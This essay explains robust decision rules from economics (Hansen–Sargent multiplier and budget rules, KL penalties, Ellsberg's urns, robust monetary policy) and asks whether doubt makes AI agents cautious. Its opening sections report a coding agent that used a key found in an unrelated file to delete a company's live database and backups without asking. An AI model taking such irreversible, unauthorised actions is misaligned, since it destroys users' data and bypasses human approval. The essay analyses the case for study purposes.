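# Do robust decision rules make AI agents that doubt their world models more cautious, and does the caution last in deployment?

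## What does it mean for an agent to doubt its world model?

Robust decision rules are methods for choosing an action when the decision maker does not fully trust its model of the world. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed an influential family of these rules, in which the decision maker imagines an opponent who can distort the model to make the chosen action turn out badly. The opponent faces a penalty that grows with the size of the distortion, and the robust choice is the action that does best against this opponent. Researchers use related rules to train AI agents to work in conditions that differ from training. Some also hope that an agent that distrusts its own predictions will be less ready to do something harmful. But "doubt" and "caution" can each mean several things, and this hope is much more plausible for some meanings than for others.

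In one accident, in April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try out changes before customers use them, when it ran into a credential problem. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, it then found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. Railway kept the database's backups on the same volume, so a single command removed both. The founder said this took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). Railway later said that it had restored the data.

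When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive fix. Live Science points out that such text follows patterns in the training data and the conversation, so it is poor evidence of what led to the command. The explanation still describes a world model in which the command would have looked sensible.

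A world model is the agent's account of how likely each outcome is, given what the agent does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the volume clears the fault in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and destroys live data in the remaining one, while asking a human first always clears the fault, a little later. That is a complete world model for a very small problem. Call it the reference model, P: the single model the agent starts from. (Economists often use "model" more broadly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that to them it means a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, whereas in reinforcement learning it means the probability law for the next state, plus a reward function. A world model is just the probability law.)

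In this literature, an agent doubts P if it chooses differently from one that believes P. It need not feel uneasy. An agent that expresses worry about a command and then runs it anyway has not doubted anything in this sense.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

In their online chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Risk means unknown outcomes with known probabilities. If the agent knew that one deletion in 10,000 reaches live data, it would face only risk.

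Ambiguity means having a list of models and not knowing how much weight to give each. For example, the agent might consider one model in which the deletion command affects only the staging environment and another in which it affects every environment that uses the same volume. Without having read Railway's documentation, the agent has no good basis for weighting the two models, though reading it would probably settle which is right.

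Under misspecification, every model on the agent's list is flawed in ways the agent cannot name in advance, and no choice of weights fixes that. A second accident seems to illustrate this. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a developer's claim that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent's job was to rebuild a testing environment. The directory contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to locations elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted what it found there. If every model on an agent's list assumes that a folder contains its own files, no weighting of those models would predict this deletion.

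The PocketOS case is harder to classify, because the public accounts don't show whether the possibility of a shared volume was on the list at a low weight or missing from it. The boundary between ambiguity and misspecification also moves. Misspecification covers whatever nobody has thought of yet, so once someone thinks of junctions and adds "this folder may point elsewhere" to the list, that flaw becomes a matter of ambiguity.

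In statistical terms, each model on the list is a likelihood, a probability distribution over outcomes, and the weights are a prior. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), the journal article behind the chapter, treats ambiguity as doubt about the prior and misspecification as doubt about the likelihoods. It calls the listed models "structured" because each is based on a substantive theory. Each structured model has many unstructured alternatives near it that have no theory behind them, and the decision maker puts no prior over these alternatives.

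### Why one probability may not express doubt

A Bayesian agent with no idea which account of the deletion command is right could give each a weight of one half and average them. Hansen and Sargent explain that if the agent then maximises expected utility, it treats drawing a model at random and then drawing an outcome from that model as equivalent to a single lottery with the averaged probabilities. So it behaves the same way whether it puts even odds on disaster because it knows nothing or because it has watched a thousand deletions.

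In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets in which people often treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Many people prefer to draw from urn A whether they bet on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from urn B fits both choices. Preferring A for red implies that the chance of red in urn B is below one half, and preferring A for black implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to one.

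A set of probabilities can explain a preference for urn A. Suppose the player thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, and judges each bet by its worst case. A bet on red in urn B is then worth $40, because there may be only 40 red balls. A bet on black in urn B is also worth $40, because there may be 60 red balls. Either bet on urn A is worth $50.

Such a player can also raise the worst case from $40 to $50 by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back in urn B. The chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the mix, provided nobody changes the mix after the toss. One of the 1989 axioms that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave for the worst-case rule is a weak preference for this kind of mixing, which they called uncertainty aversion. Someone who maximises expected value never strictly gains from tossing a coin between two equally good bets.

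None of this proves that an agent *ought* to choose as Ellsberg's bettors do. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms imply that a consistent person acts on a single probability distribution, so a defender of the axioms can say the bettors are confused. Savage himself seems not to have been fully satisfied. Hansen and Sargent quote a 1957 letter to the philosopher Karl Popper in which Savage offers to adopt any good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision, "but I despair of finding one".

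The urns are also an imperfect illustration of misspecification. Giordani and Söderlind (2004) present the paradox as motivation for Hansen and Sargent's approach, but urn B is strictly a case of ambiguity, because the player can list all 101 possible mixtures. The player's model would be misspecified if the truth were not on that list, for example if the urn contained a green ball or had a hole in the bottom.

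### Measuring the distance between models

Nobody can list the unknown flaws in a model, so the theory limits their size. The usual measure of size is the KL divergence, or relative entropy. The divergence of an alternative model Q from P is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over all possible outcomes x, weighted by their probabilities under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

An agent might believe a coin is fair (P) when it in fact lands heads 60% of the time (Q). Heads is 1.2 times as likely under Q as under P, and the natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182. Tails is 0.8 times as likely, which gives −0.223. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 yields 0.109 − 0.089, or a divergence of about 0.02 nats. This is the average evidence against P from each toss, so one toss provides very little evidence. Over a hundred independent tosses the divergence adds up to about 2 nats, or odds of about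 7.5 to one in favour of the biased coin.

If the chance that a deletion destroys live data rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected damage goes up tenfold, but the divergence is only 0.0014 nats, about a fourteenth of the coin's. Models that differ only in the odds of a rare event are close together on this scale because it takes a great many trials to tell them apart.

If P gives an outcome zero probability and Q does not, the divergence is infinite. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) consider only alternatives that give zero probability to the same outcomes as the reference model. Q can still differ from P quite freely. In their main example, the reference model is a linear system hit by random shocks, and Q shifts the average shock away from zero. A shift of one fifth of a standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.02 nats,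 the same as the biased coin. The shift may depend on the whole history of the system, so Q can represent errors in the reference model's dynamics as well as extra noise.

### Three ways to choose

An agent that maximises expected value treats P as true and picks the action with the best average result. An agent that follows the max-min rule picks the action with the best worst case over a set of models. An agent that follows the multiplier rule picks the action with the best value when an opponent, usually called "nature", can replace P with any Q but incurs a penalty of theta times the KL divergence of Q from P.

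Suppose that in the deletion problem an immediate fix is worth 10, a fix after asking is worth 5, and losing the live data is worth −10,000. Under P, deleting is worth about 9 on average and asking is worth 5, so the first agent deletes. If the max-min agent considers every chance of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, deleting is worth roughly zero in the worst case, so this agent asks. Under the multiplier rule, the choice depends on theta. An infinite theta rules out any distortion of P, so the agent trusts P again. As theta shrinks towards zero, nature can make the disaster almost certain. Nature here is a device for calculation, and using the rule doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

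The budget rule is the max-min rule applied to the set of all models within a fixed divergence of P. Hansen and Sargent (2010) discuss it as "constraint preferences", alongside "multiplier preferences", in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*.

The ideas came from control engineering and decision theory. Until about 1975, control engineers designed policies on the assumption that their model of the machine was right, and they found that some of these policies performed much worse than they should have. From the mid-1970s they built tools for designing policies that would work across a set of models close to the original one, judged by the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler arrived at a similar worst-case rule from Ellsberg's paradox. Macroeconomists had meanwhile borrowed the older control theory, which assumed the model was right, for the agents in their own models. Hansen and Sargent found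 this odd, because the economists doubted those models. For instance, they filtered seasonal swings out of their data because they thought the models handled those swings badly, yet the agents in the models had no such doubts. The 2001 paper used the engineers' mathematics to give the agents the same doubts as the economists. A year later, *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) connected the two traditions by interpreting the engineers' set of perturbed models as Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of probabilities.

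In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini published axioms for a broad class of penalised rules, citing Hansen and Sargent's work as motivation. Hansen and Sargent now argue that in their own framework, where the unknown state is which model on the list is correct, those axioms capture doubt about the prior but not the fear of misspecification that prompted the 2001 work. They can still express that fear with a penalty of the same general form, placed on the likelihood. But the standard axiomatic framework does not cover a decision maker who has both worries, according to the online chapter. So the rule has less axiomatic support as a response to unknown flaws than as a response to unknown weights.

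### Four senses of caution

People who hope that doubt will make an agent cautious may mean any of four behaviors, and the PocketOS agent could have shown each of them.

The agent could have preferred actions whose outcomes vary little, for example by copying the volume elsewhere before touching it, so that the worst result would be a nuisance. It could have acted less, by leaving the volume alone and reporting that the task had failed. It could have deferred to a human, by drafting the command and waiting for Crane's approval. Or it could have avoided untried actions, by using only commands the team had already run in that environment.

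An agent can easily be cautious in one of these senses but not in another. Making a copy first narrows the range of outcomes but requires an extra action. An agent that leaves a filling disk alone acts less but risks a server crash overnight. A clean-up script that has run every night for a year is familiar, yet it may delete thousands of files without anyone's approval. An agent that always defers will run a command that has never been tried before as soon as a tired engineer approves it.

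Doubt about a model does not correspond neatly to any of the four. Ellsberg's bettors choose urn A, where the chance of winning is one half, which gives a win-or-nothing bet the widest possible spread. In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, Onatski and Stock worked out what a central bank should do if it distrusts a small model of the US economy and plans for the worst case. In most of their cases, the doubtful bank's policy was more aggressive than that of a bank that trusted the model.

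## How does the multiplier rule choose an action?

The multiplier rule, from Hansen and Sargent's *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), picks the action with the highest value, calculated as follows:

value = minimum over Q of { E_Q[u] + theta · KL(Q, P) }

Here u is the payoff of an outcome, and E_Q[u] is the action's average payoff if Q is true. A Q that makes bad outcomes more likely lowers the average payoff but raises the divergence, and the penalty for divergence is added back in the agent's favour. Theta is the penalty per nat of divergence, in units of payoff. At theta 20, one nat of distortion helps nature only if it lowers the average payoff by more than 20.

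### The worst-case distribution

Suppose nature has found its best Q. Moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another then cannot lower the total any further. The effect of adding a sliver to outcome x is u(x) + theta·log(Q(x)/P(x)) + theta, which is the derivative of the total with respect to Q(x). This has to be the same for every outcome, because otherwise nature could gain by moving probability from a high one to a low one. Solving for Q gives

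Q(x) proportional to P(x) · exp(−u(x)/theta)

Nature multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially as the payoff falls. Dividing by Z = E_P[exp(−u/theta)] makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is W, the worst-case distribution.

Taking logarithms of W gives u(x) = −theta·log(W(x)/P(x)) − theta·log Z. Substituting this into nature's total shows that for any Q,

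E_Q[u] + theta·KL(Q, P) = theta·KL(Q, W) − theta·log Z

The divergence of Q from W is zero when Q equals W and positive otherwise. The minimum is therefore at W, and the action is worth

−theta · log E_P[exp(−u/theta)]

In *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, Hashidate (2026) proves the result with the same identity, which probabilists call the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The formula is useful in practice because the agent can estimate an average under P by sampling from its own world model, instead of searching through alternative models.

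### A worked example

A risky action pays +10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, so its average payoff is 8.9. A safe action always pays 5, so its average payoff is 5 under every Q, and its value under the multiplier rule is 5 for any theta.

For the risky action at theta 100, Z is 0.99·exp(−0.1) + 0.01·exp(1), or about 0.923. The value is −100·log(0.923), or about 8.0, so the agent takes the risk. At theta 20, Z is 0.99·exp(−0.5) + 0.01·exp(5), or about 2.08, and the value is −14.7.

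| theta | Chance of disaster under W | Divergence of W from P (nats) | Average payoff under W | Value of risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1% | 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 | risky |
| 100 | 2.9% | 0.013 | 6.8 | 8.0 | risky |
| 50 | 8.4% | 0.11 | 0.8 | 6.1 | risky |
| about 42 | 12% | 0.20 | −3.3 | 5.0 | either |
| 20 | 71% | 2.7 | −68 | −14.7 | safe |
| near zero | almost 100% | 4.6 | −100 | −100 | safe |

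With only two outcomes, W is quick to find. Nature multiplies the odds of disaster, which start at 1 to 99, by exp(110/theta), where 110 is the gap between the two payoffs. The odds roughly triple at theta 100 and grow by a factor of about 245 at theta 20.

The top and bottom rows show the two limits. As theta grows, exp(−u/theta) approaches 1 for every outcome, W returns to P, and the value approaches the plain average. As theta falls towards zero, the worst outcome outweighs the rest, and the value falls to the worst payoff that P allows. Probability then hardly matters, so a one-in-a-billion disaster counts the same as a one-in-three disaster.

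The rule can only guard against outcomes that P allows. W multiplies the probabilities in P, so an outcome with zero probability under P still has zero probability at every theta. If an agent's world model gives zero probability to a folder that points elsewhere, as may have happened in the Claude Code accident, no amount of this kind of doubt will protect the files.

The effect of a given theta also depends on the scale of the payoffs. In the deletion problem from the previous section, where the penalty for losing the data was 10,000, the agent switches from deleting to asking when theta is near 3,760. If a designer doubles every payoff, they must also double theta to keep the agent's choices the same.

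Sampling can also make the agent overvalue the risky action. At theta 20 the disaster supplies 71% of Z, even though it has a probability of only 1% under P. An agent that estimates Z from fifty simulated outcomes has about a 60% chance of seeing no disaster, and it will then value the risky action at 10.

### Mean minus variance

When theta is large compared with the spread of payoffs, the value is approximately

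mean − variance / (2·theta)

This is exact if payoffs follow a normal distribution. QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* works out that case. Nature leaves the variance unchanged and lowers the mean by variance/theta. The action's value falls by only half as much, because the penalty adds back the other half.

For a fair coin that pays 0 or 20, the variance approximation at theta 20 gives 7.5, and the exact value is 7.6. The approximation is much less accurate for a rare disaster, because it drops the terms that produce most of the rule's penalty for such outcomes. The risky action has a variance of about 120, so at theta 20 the approximation gives 5.9, but the exact value is −14.7. An agent using the approximation would take the risk until theta fell to about 15, whereas one using the full rule would stop at 42.

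### Is the worst case what the agent believes?

The table's probabilities of disaster (71% at theta 20, 12% at theta 42 and 2.9% at theta 100) give a useful picture of the agent's pessimism, but the agent doesn't always choose as if it believed them. An agent that believed disaster had a 12% chance would value the risky action at −3.3 and refuse it. At theta 42 the multiplier agent is indifferent, because it adds nature's penalty of 8.3 back to that value. At theta 50 it even takes the risk, although the safe action would do better if W were true.

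Hansen and colleagues show that if it makes no difference whether the agent or nature moves first, the robust choice is also the best choice for an ordinary agent that believes one fixed, pessimistic distribution. This condition can fail when the agent must choose all or nothing. If the agent can instead split its choice between the risky and safe actions in any proportion, at theta 50 it will put about 70% into the risky one. For that mixture, the probability of disaster under W is 4.5%. An ordinary agent that believed this figure would find the two actions equally good, so the 70% mixture would be among its best choices too.

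### A penalty and a budget

Under the budget rule, nature has a fixed divergence budget of eta nats, and the agent adds no penalty back. If eta is 0.034, nature can raise the chance of disaster to 4.5%, which makes the risky action worth exactly 5. A larger budget makes the agent choose the safe action.

Lagrange multipliers connect the two rules. To minimise E_Q[u] while keeping the divergence below eta, one can attach a price theta to the constraint and solve

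budget value = maximum over theta of { −theta · log E_P[exp(−u/theta)] − theta · eta }

The first term is the multiplier value. The theta that solves this problem is a shadow price, the rate at which the worst-case average falls as the budget grows. For the risky action and a budget of 0.034 nats, theta is about 71. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalised problem as a soft version of the budget problem, in which the designer fixes the Lagrange multiplier in advance instead of calculating it.

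The theta that corresponds to a fixed budget depends on the action, as Hansen and colleagues point out. It is zero for the safe action, because a larger budget would not let nature lower that action's payoff. If the designer fixes theta instead, the amount of distortion varies, and nature distorts the model more where distortion does more damage. At theta 20, the distortion is 2.7 nats for the risky action, 0.11 nats for the coin that pays 0 or 20, and zero for the safe action. In their 2016 slides, *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, Hansen and Sargent explain that a budget fixes the same set of models for every plan, while theta fixes only the penalty.

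For any one decision, some penalty theta still makes the multiplier rule choose the same action as the budget rule. An action's budget value is the maximum, over all thetas, of its multiplier value minus theta·eta. If the budget rule picks action A, A reaches this maximum at the theta that solves its Lagrange problem. At that theta, a rival's multiplier value minus theta·eta is no higher than the rival's budget value, which is no higher than A's. So the multiplier rule also picks A at that theta. But Hansen and colleagues show that no single theta matches a given budget across all comparisons.

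The converse does not always hold. At theta 50 the multiplier agent takes the risky action, and nature's worst-case model is 0.11 nats from the agent's own. An agent that guards against every model within 0.11 nats would choose the safe action, because its rule does not add a penalty term to the risky action's value. The two rules agree again when it makes no difference whether the agent or nature moves first.

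What I would expect to matter most for an agent's behaviour is how the rules respond to stakes.

If the agent can put just a tenth into the risky action and the rest into the safe one, it could gain 5.5 or lose 5.5. At theta 20 this mix is worth about 5.4, and the agent accepts it, though it refuses the full gamble. Under the budget rule the size of the stake makes no difference, so an agent that refuses the whole gamble also refuses a tenth of it. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, identify this property, called certainty independence, as what sets budget-style rules apart. It requires that mixing two options with the same sure payoff never reverses their ranking. A multiplier agent, by contrast, nearly trusts its model when the stakes are small and moves toward worst-case reasoning as they grow.

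### Decisions with many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly cares about where an action leads as well as what it pays now. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, r the immediate payoff, and beta the discount factor, a number below one that shrinks later payoffs. The multiplier rule becomes

V(s) = maximum over actions of { r − beta · theta · log E_P[exp(−V(s')/theta)] }

where s' is the next state. An agent that trusted P would use the plain average of V(s') in place of the expression with the logarithm. If +10 and −100 are the values of two possible next states, then at theta 100 and beta 0.9 the risky action contributes 0.9 × 8.0, or 7.2, to today's value.

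At each step, nature shifts probability towards next states with low values, even if nothing bad happens in them immediately. Deleting a spare backup may do no immediate harm, but it leads to a state in which the next disk failure would destroy the data, and nature will make that failure more likely.

The multiplier rule applies the exponential formula at each step, which keeps theta constant. Applying the formula once, to the discounted sum of all payoffs, gives a different rule. Factoring beta out of the exponent shows that the effective penalty would then be theta/beta one step ahead, theta/beta² two steps ahead, and so on. The agent would have less doubt about later steps, and its policy would depend on how long ago it started. Notation also varies. Rawat puts the discount factor inside the exponent, which amounts to leaving nature's penalty undiscounted, so a theta from one formula doesn't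 carry over unchanged to the other.

The penalty is also easier to compute with than a lifetime budget. If nature has one budget for the whole future, the agent's calculation has to track how much remains. Hansen and colleagues add the remaining budget as an extra state variable, then show that along the solution the agent's choices don't depend on it. With a fixed penalty there is no budget to track, because nature can always distort the model further at the same penalty per unit. Many reinforcement learning methods instead give nature a fresh budget for every state and action. Rawat notes that ordinary value iteration, which repeatedly updates V until it settles, still converges in that case if nature's options for one state and action don't depend on its choices for others, but that without this condition the problem is NP-hard.

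### Doubt or dislike of risk?

Because the logarithm is increasing, ranking actions by −theta · log E_P[exp(−u/theta)] gives the same order as ranking them by E_P[−exp(−u/theta)]. The second expression doesn't involve nature or alternative models. It is the expected utility of an agent that believes P completely and dislikes risk because its utility curve flattens as payoffs rise. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, with coefficient 1/theta. In finance, the first expression with its sign reversed is called the entropic risk measure.

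Hansen and colleagues show that the multiplier rule leads to the same decisions at every step as risk-sensitive control, an earlier method from control engineering that David Jacobson introduced in 1973. They write that the two problems "differ only in their interpretation".

An observer who sees only the agent's choices among uncertain actions therefore cannot tell whether the agent doubts its model or trusts the model and dislikes risk. Even a long record of choices may not help. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* gives an example from a saving model that Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini fitted to US data in 1999. A consumer who doubts the forecast of future income saves more as a precaution, but a consumer who trusts the forecast and is slightly more patient also saves more. In the lecture's calibration, a small amount of doubt has the same effect on saving as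 raising the quarterly discount factor from 0.9971 to 0.9995. The two consumers would still price financial assets differently, because the doubtful one values them using the distorted probabilities.

Experiments can separate the two explanations if they include some probabilities that the agent doesn't doubt. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, uses Ellsberg's urns, where the agent doubts the probabilities for urn B, whose mix is unknown, but not those for urn A. If the agent values money linearly, the $100 bet on urn A is worth $50 to it. At a theta of 100, the same bet on urn B is worth −100·log(½ + ½·exp(−1)), or about $38. So if the agent would pay at most about $12 to switch from urn B to urn A, its theta is about 100. If the agent also dislikes ordinary risk, Strzalecki first measures that dislike from the agent's price for the bet on urn A, then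 finds theta from its price for the bet on urn B.

The method requires the agent to exempt urn A from doubt. For a software agent, a trusted random number generator might serve as urn A. An agent that applied one theta to everything, including fair coins, would behave exactly like a risk-averse one, leaving no premium to measure.

The distinction between doubting a model and disliking risk matters in practice even where both produce the same behaviour. Better data is a reason to doubt a model less, but not to change one's taste for risk. Hansen and colleagues also note that the equivalence disappears when nature can distort only some sources of randomness.

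### Why this penalty?

The KL divergence makes the algebra easy, but Strzalecki gives a better reason to build an agent around it. He starts from the broad class of penalised rules that Maccheroni and co-authors axiomatised, and adds one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two plans have the same result whenever some event happens, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared result is.

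Suppose two clean-up plans both stop and call an engineer if the storage volume turns out to be shared, and differ only if it isn't. By the sure-thing principle, changing both plans to wait until morning in the shared case should not affect their ranking. The multiplier rule satisfies this principle because E_P[exp(−u/theta)] is a sum over outcomes, so the terms for the shared case are the same for both plans and cancel. The budget rule can violate the principle because it limits the total distortion of the probabilities, so changing the shared case can alter how much they are distorted elsewhere.

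Strzalecki proves that if at least three distinct events matter to the agent, the multiplier rules are the only rules in the penalised class that satisfy the sure-thing principle. (Plain expected utility counts as the multiplier rule with infinite theta.) In outline, the sure-thing principle and the other axioms together imply that the agent ranks actions by the average of some function of their payoffs. Every rule in the penalised class also keeps the same ranking when the same amount is added to all payoffs. The only increasing, concave functions that meet both conditions are the straight line and the negative exponential. The exponential corresponds to a KL penalty and to no other measure of distance.

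This result is strong if one accepts the axioms, but each of them is open to question. An agent that ignores a constant added to every payoff takes the same risks with a large reserve as it would if a single loss could ruin it, unless the payoffs already reflect the difference. Hansen and Sargent also object that Strzalecki's axioms, like those of Maccheroni and co-authors, capture doubt about the prior but not the fear of misspecification.

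### Doubting models and doubting the weights on them

An agent with several world models may doubt both the models and the weights it puts on them, and may doubt one more than the other. Hashidate studies a rule with a penalty lambda for nature's distortions of an individual model and a penalty xi for its distortions of the weights. Hansen and Sargent used this structure in 2007 and noted that the two layers merge into one when the penalties are equal. Hashidate proves that they merge only in that case. The agent can then average its models into a single P and apply the ordinary multiplier rule, but if the penalties differ, no choice of P and theta reproduces its decisions.

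Two bets show why. Each pays 0 or 20, and the average of the agent's two models gives each result a probability of one half. Both models give even odds for the first bet. For the second, 0 is almost certain under one model and 20 is almost certain under the other. An agent that averaged its models before valuing the bets would value them equally. An agent that instead keeps the models separate, with lambda at 100 and xi at 20, doubts the weights more than the models. It values the first bet at about 9.5 and the second at about 7.6. In general, the agent's effective caution depends on how much of an action's variance comes from disagreement between the models. Because that share varies between actions, an observer can estimate lambda and xi separately.

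An agent that averages an ensemble of world models and then applies one theta therefore assumes that it distrusts to the same degree the models and the weights it gives them. In the PocketOS case, an averaged model would not show whether the risk came from a random fault or from the agent not knowing how the storage worked.

Andrews and colleagues relax the rule in another way. The ordinary penalty is the same for all errors of equal divergence, though people often trust some parts of a model more than others. Their constrained multiplier rule holds the trusted parts fixed and applies the usual penalty when nature distorts the rest. Suppose that half of the 1% chance of disaster in the earlier example comes from hardware faults, whose rate the agent knows well, and half from commands that do something unexpected. If nature can distort only the second half, the risky action at theta 20 is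 worth about −6.5 instead of −14.7.

When the trusted parts are averages, such as a known failure rate, the new rule has a formula almost as simple as the old one. The agent computes the multiplier value as though it could add side bets on the trusted quantities at odds that are fair under P, choosing the bets that help it most. Nature cannot make those bets unfair, so they offset some of the damage. Under the axiom behind the rule, which has a similar form, the agent strictly prefers an uncertain option to a sure one exactly when it can split each into two parts so that a pure budget agent would strictly prefer the uncertain option's first part to the sure option's first part, and a pure multiplier agent would strictly prefer the uncertain option's second part to the sure option's second part.

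The paper is about statistical estimation, where the "action" is a formula for turning data into an estimate. With large samples and squared errors, a researcher who expresses general doubt about the model through the plain multiplier penalty should still use maximum likelihood, the standard method for someone who trusts the model completely. The best estimate changes only when the researcher also trusts certain finer features of the data, such as how much some averages vary from sample to sample.

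## Does this kind of doubt always make an agent more cautious?

This kind of doubt does not always make an agent more cautious. The multiplier rule moves an agent away from options whose payoffs vary widely under its world model, especially those with a small chance of disaster. Whether the agent then does less depends on which option has that chance of disaster.

Suppose a company's storage disk is filling up overnight. The payoffs are the same as in the previous section's example, but now the risk lies in doing nothing. Leaving the disk alone usually yields +10, but there is a 1% chance that the server crashes and corrupts the data, which is worth −100. Deleting old log files yields a sure 5. As before, the agent switches to the sure 5 once theta falls below about 42, but this time switching means deleting files. An option's value depends only on its payoffs and probabilities, not on whether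 people would call it "acting".

Robust rules don't automatically favor deferring to a human either. Suppose the agent can page an engineer who will take half the night to answer. The chance of a crash is then 0.5%, and any other outcome is worth 7. Under P, leaving the disk alone is worth 8.9 on average, asking 6.5 and deleting 5. At theta 20, the three values are −14.7, −7.3 and 5. Doubt has reversed the order, so the agent deletes files without asking.

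The 5 is certain only according to the agent's model. The worst case the agent considers cannot include a danger that the model rules out, so doubt can push the agent towards an option whose danger the model omits. Adding a risk from deletion to the model helps only if its probability is high enough. At theta 20, the agent still deletes without asking if it puts the chance of a −100 disaster from deleting below about 0.45%.

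### Choosing how hard to act

An agent often has to choose how strongly to act, as well as whether to act. In 1967 the economist William Brainard studied this choice for a policymaker who is unsure how large a policy's effect will be. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) compares Brainard's answer with the answer from worst-case reasoning.

A central bank wants to keep inflation on target. It can see that inflation will miss the target by x if it does nothing. Changing its interest rate by r reduces the miss by (k + e)·r, where k is the bank's estimate of the policy's strength and e is the unknown error in that estimate. Brainard's bank knows the distribution of e, which has mean zero and variance v. It minimises the expected square of the remaining miss:

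(x − k·r)² + v·r² + the variance of any background noise

A larger r brings the average miss closer to zero, but it also multiplies the error e. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = x / (k + v/k)

If k is 1 and the standard deviation of e is 0.5, the bank responds with 0.8x, which corrects four-fifths of the expected miss. A full correction would raise the expected squared miss from 0.20x² to 0.25x². The background noise doesn't affect the choice because it is the same whatever the bank does.

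Economists call this restraint attenuation, and here the multiplier rule strengthens it. Suppose e is normally distributed, x is 1, there is no background noise, and the payoff is minus the squared miss. Lowering theta from infinity to 0.5 then reduces the response from 0.8 to about 0.7, and the response approaches zero as theta does. Doing nothing protects the bank completely from errors in k, so in this problem more doubt leads to less action.

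Barlevy then supposes that the bank knows only that e lies between a and b, an interval that includes zero. The bank chooses the response with the best worst case, which is a max-min rule over a set of models, with no KL penalty and no probabilities within the interval. Such limited knowledge is common in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) surveys attempts to measure two central quantities in monetary policy, and ends with what economists can conclude when credible methods give a range instead of a single number.

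The squared miss is a convex function of e, so the worst case is always at one end of the interval. If the weak end gives the larger miss, the bank can improve its worst case by responding more, and if the strong end does, by responding less. The best response makes the two misses equal:

r = x / (k + (a + b)/2)

This holds as long as k + a is positive. If k + a is zero or negative, the policy might have no effect or push inflation the wrong way. Any response could then leave a miss at least as large as x, so the bank does nothing. The results below are for k = 1.

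| Interval for e | Possible strength of the policy | Robust response | Worst miss with robust response | Worst miss with response x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | x | 0.50x | 0.50x |
| −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.77x | 0.38x | 0.80x |
| −0.8 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.43x | 0.71x | 0.80x |
| −1.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.5 | 0 | 1.00x | 1.10x |

The intervals in the top three rows are equally wide, so the bank is equally uncertain in each. It responds less strongly if the policy may be much stronger than it thinks, and more strongly if the policy may be much weaker. When the interval is symmetric, it responds exactly as if it knew k. A bank that followed Brainard and treated every value from −0.5 to 0.5 as equally likely would respond with 0.92x, so here the bank that plans for the worst responds more strongly.

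The robust response drops to zero abruptly. If e can range from −0.99 to 0.5, the robust response is 1.32x, but if the lower limit is −1.01, it is zero. Yet with the limit at −0.99, responding by 1.32x makes the worst miss only about 1% smaller than doing nothing would. If e is in fact zero, a bank that responds by 1.32x overshoots by 0.32x, while a bank that does nothing misses by the full x. Barlevy writes that this has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect", because a tiny difference in one extreme case decides a choice that matters a great deal in the others.

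### Why doubt made central banks bolder

Most of the early research on robust monetary policy found that a central bank should respond more strongly when it doubts its model. The study closest to the multiplier rule is Sargent (1999), a comment on Laurence Ball's *Policy Rules for Open Economies*. Sargent took Ball's model of a small open economy and assumed that the central bank distrusts it. He used risk-sensitive control, which leads to the same decisions as the multiplier rule. As doubt rose from zero to the highest level he tried, the interest rate's response to output rose from 1.04 to 1.55, and its response to long-run inflation rose from 0.82 to 2.08.

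Ball's model treats each period's shocks as independent of earlier ones. Worst-case shocks can instead depend on the state of the economy, so that one inflationary shock tends to bring more. Sargent calculated them and found that they were larger and more persistent than the model assumed. A bank that plans for a run of inflationary shocks raises its interest rate further after the first one than a bank that expects no more. Sargent concluded that "caution" here "does not translate into 'doing less'". The bolder policy reduced the largest effect that any pattern of shocks could have on the economy, but performed worse if Ball's model was right.

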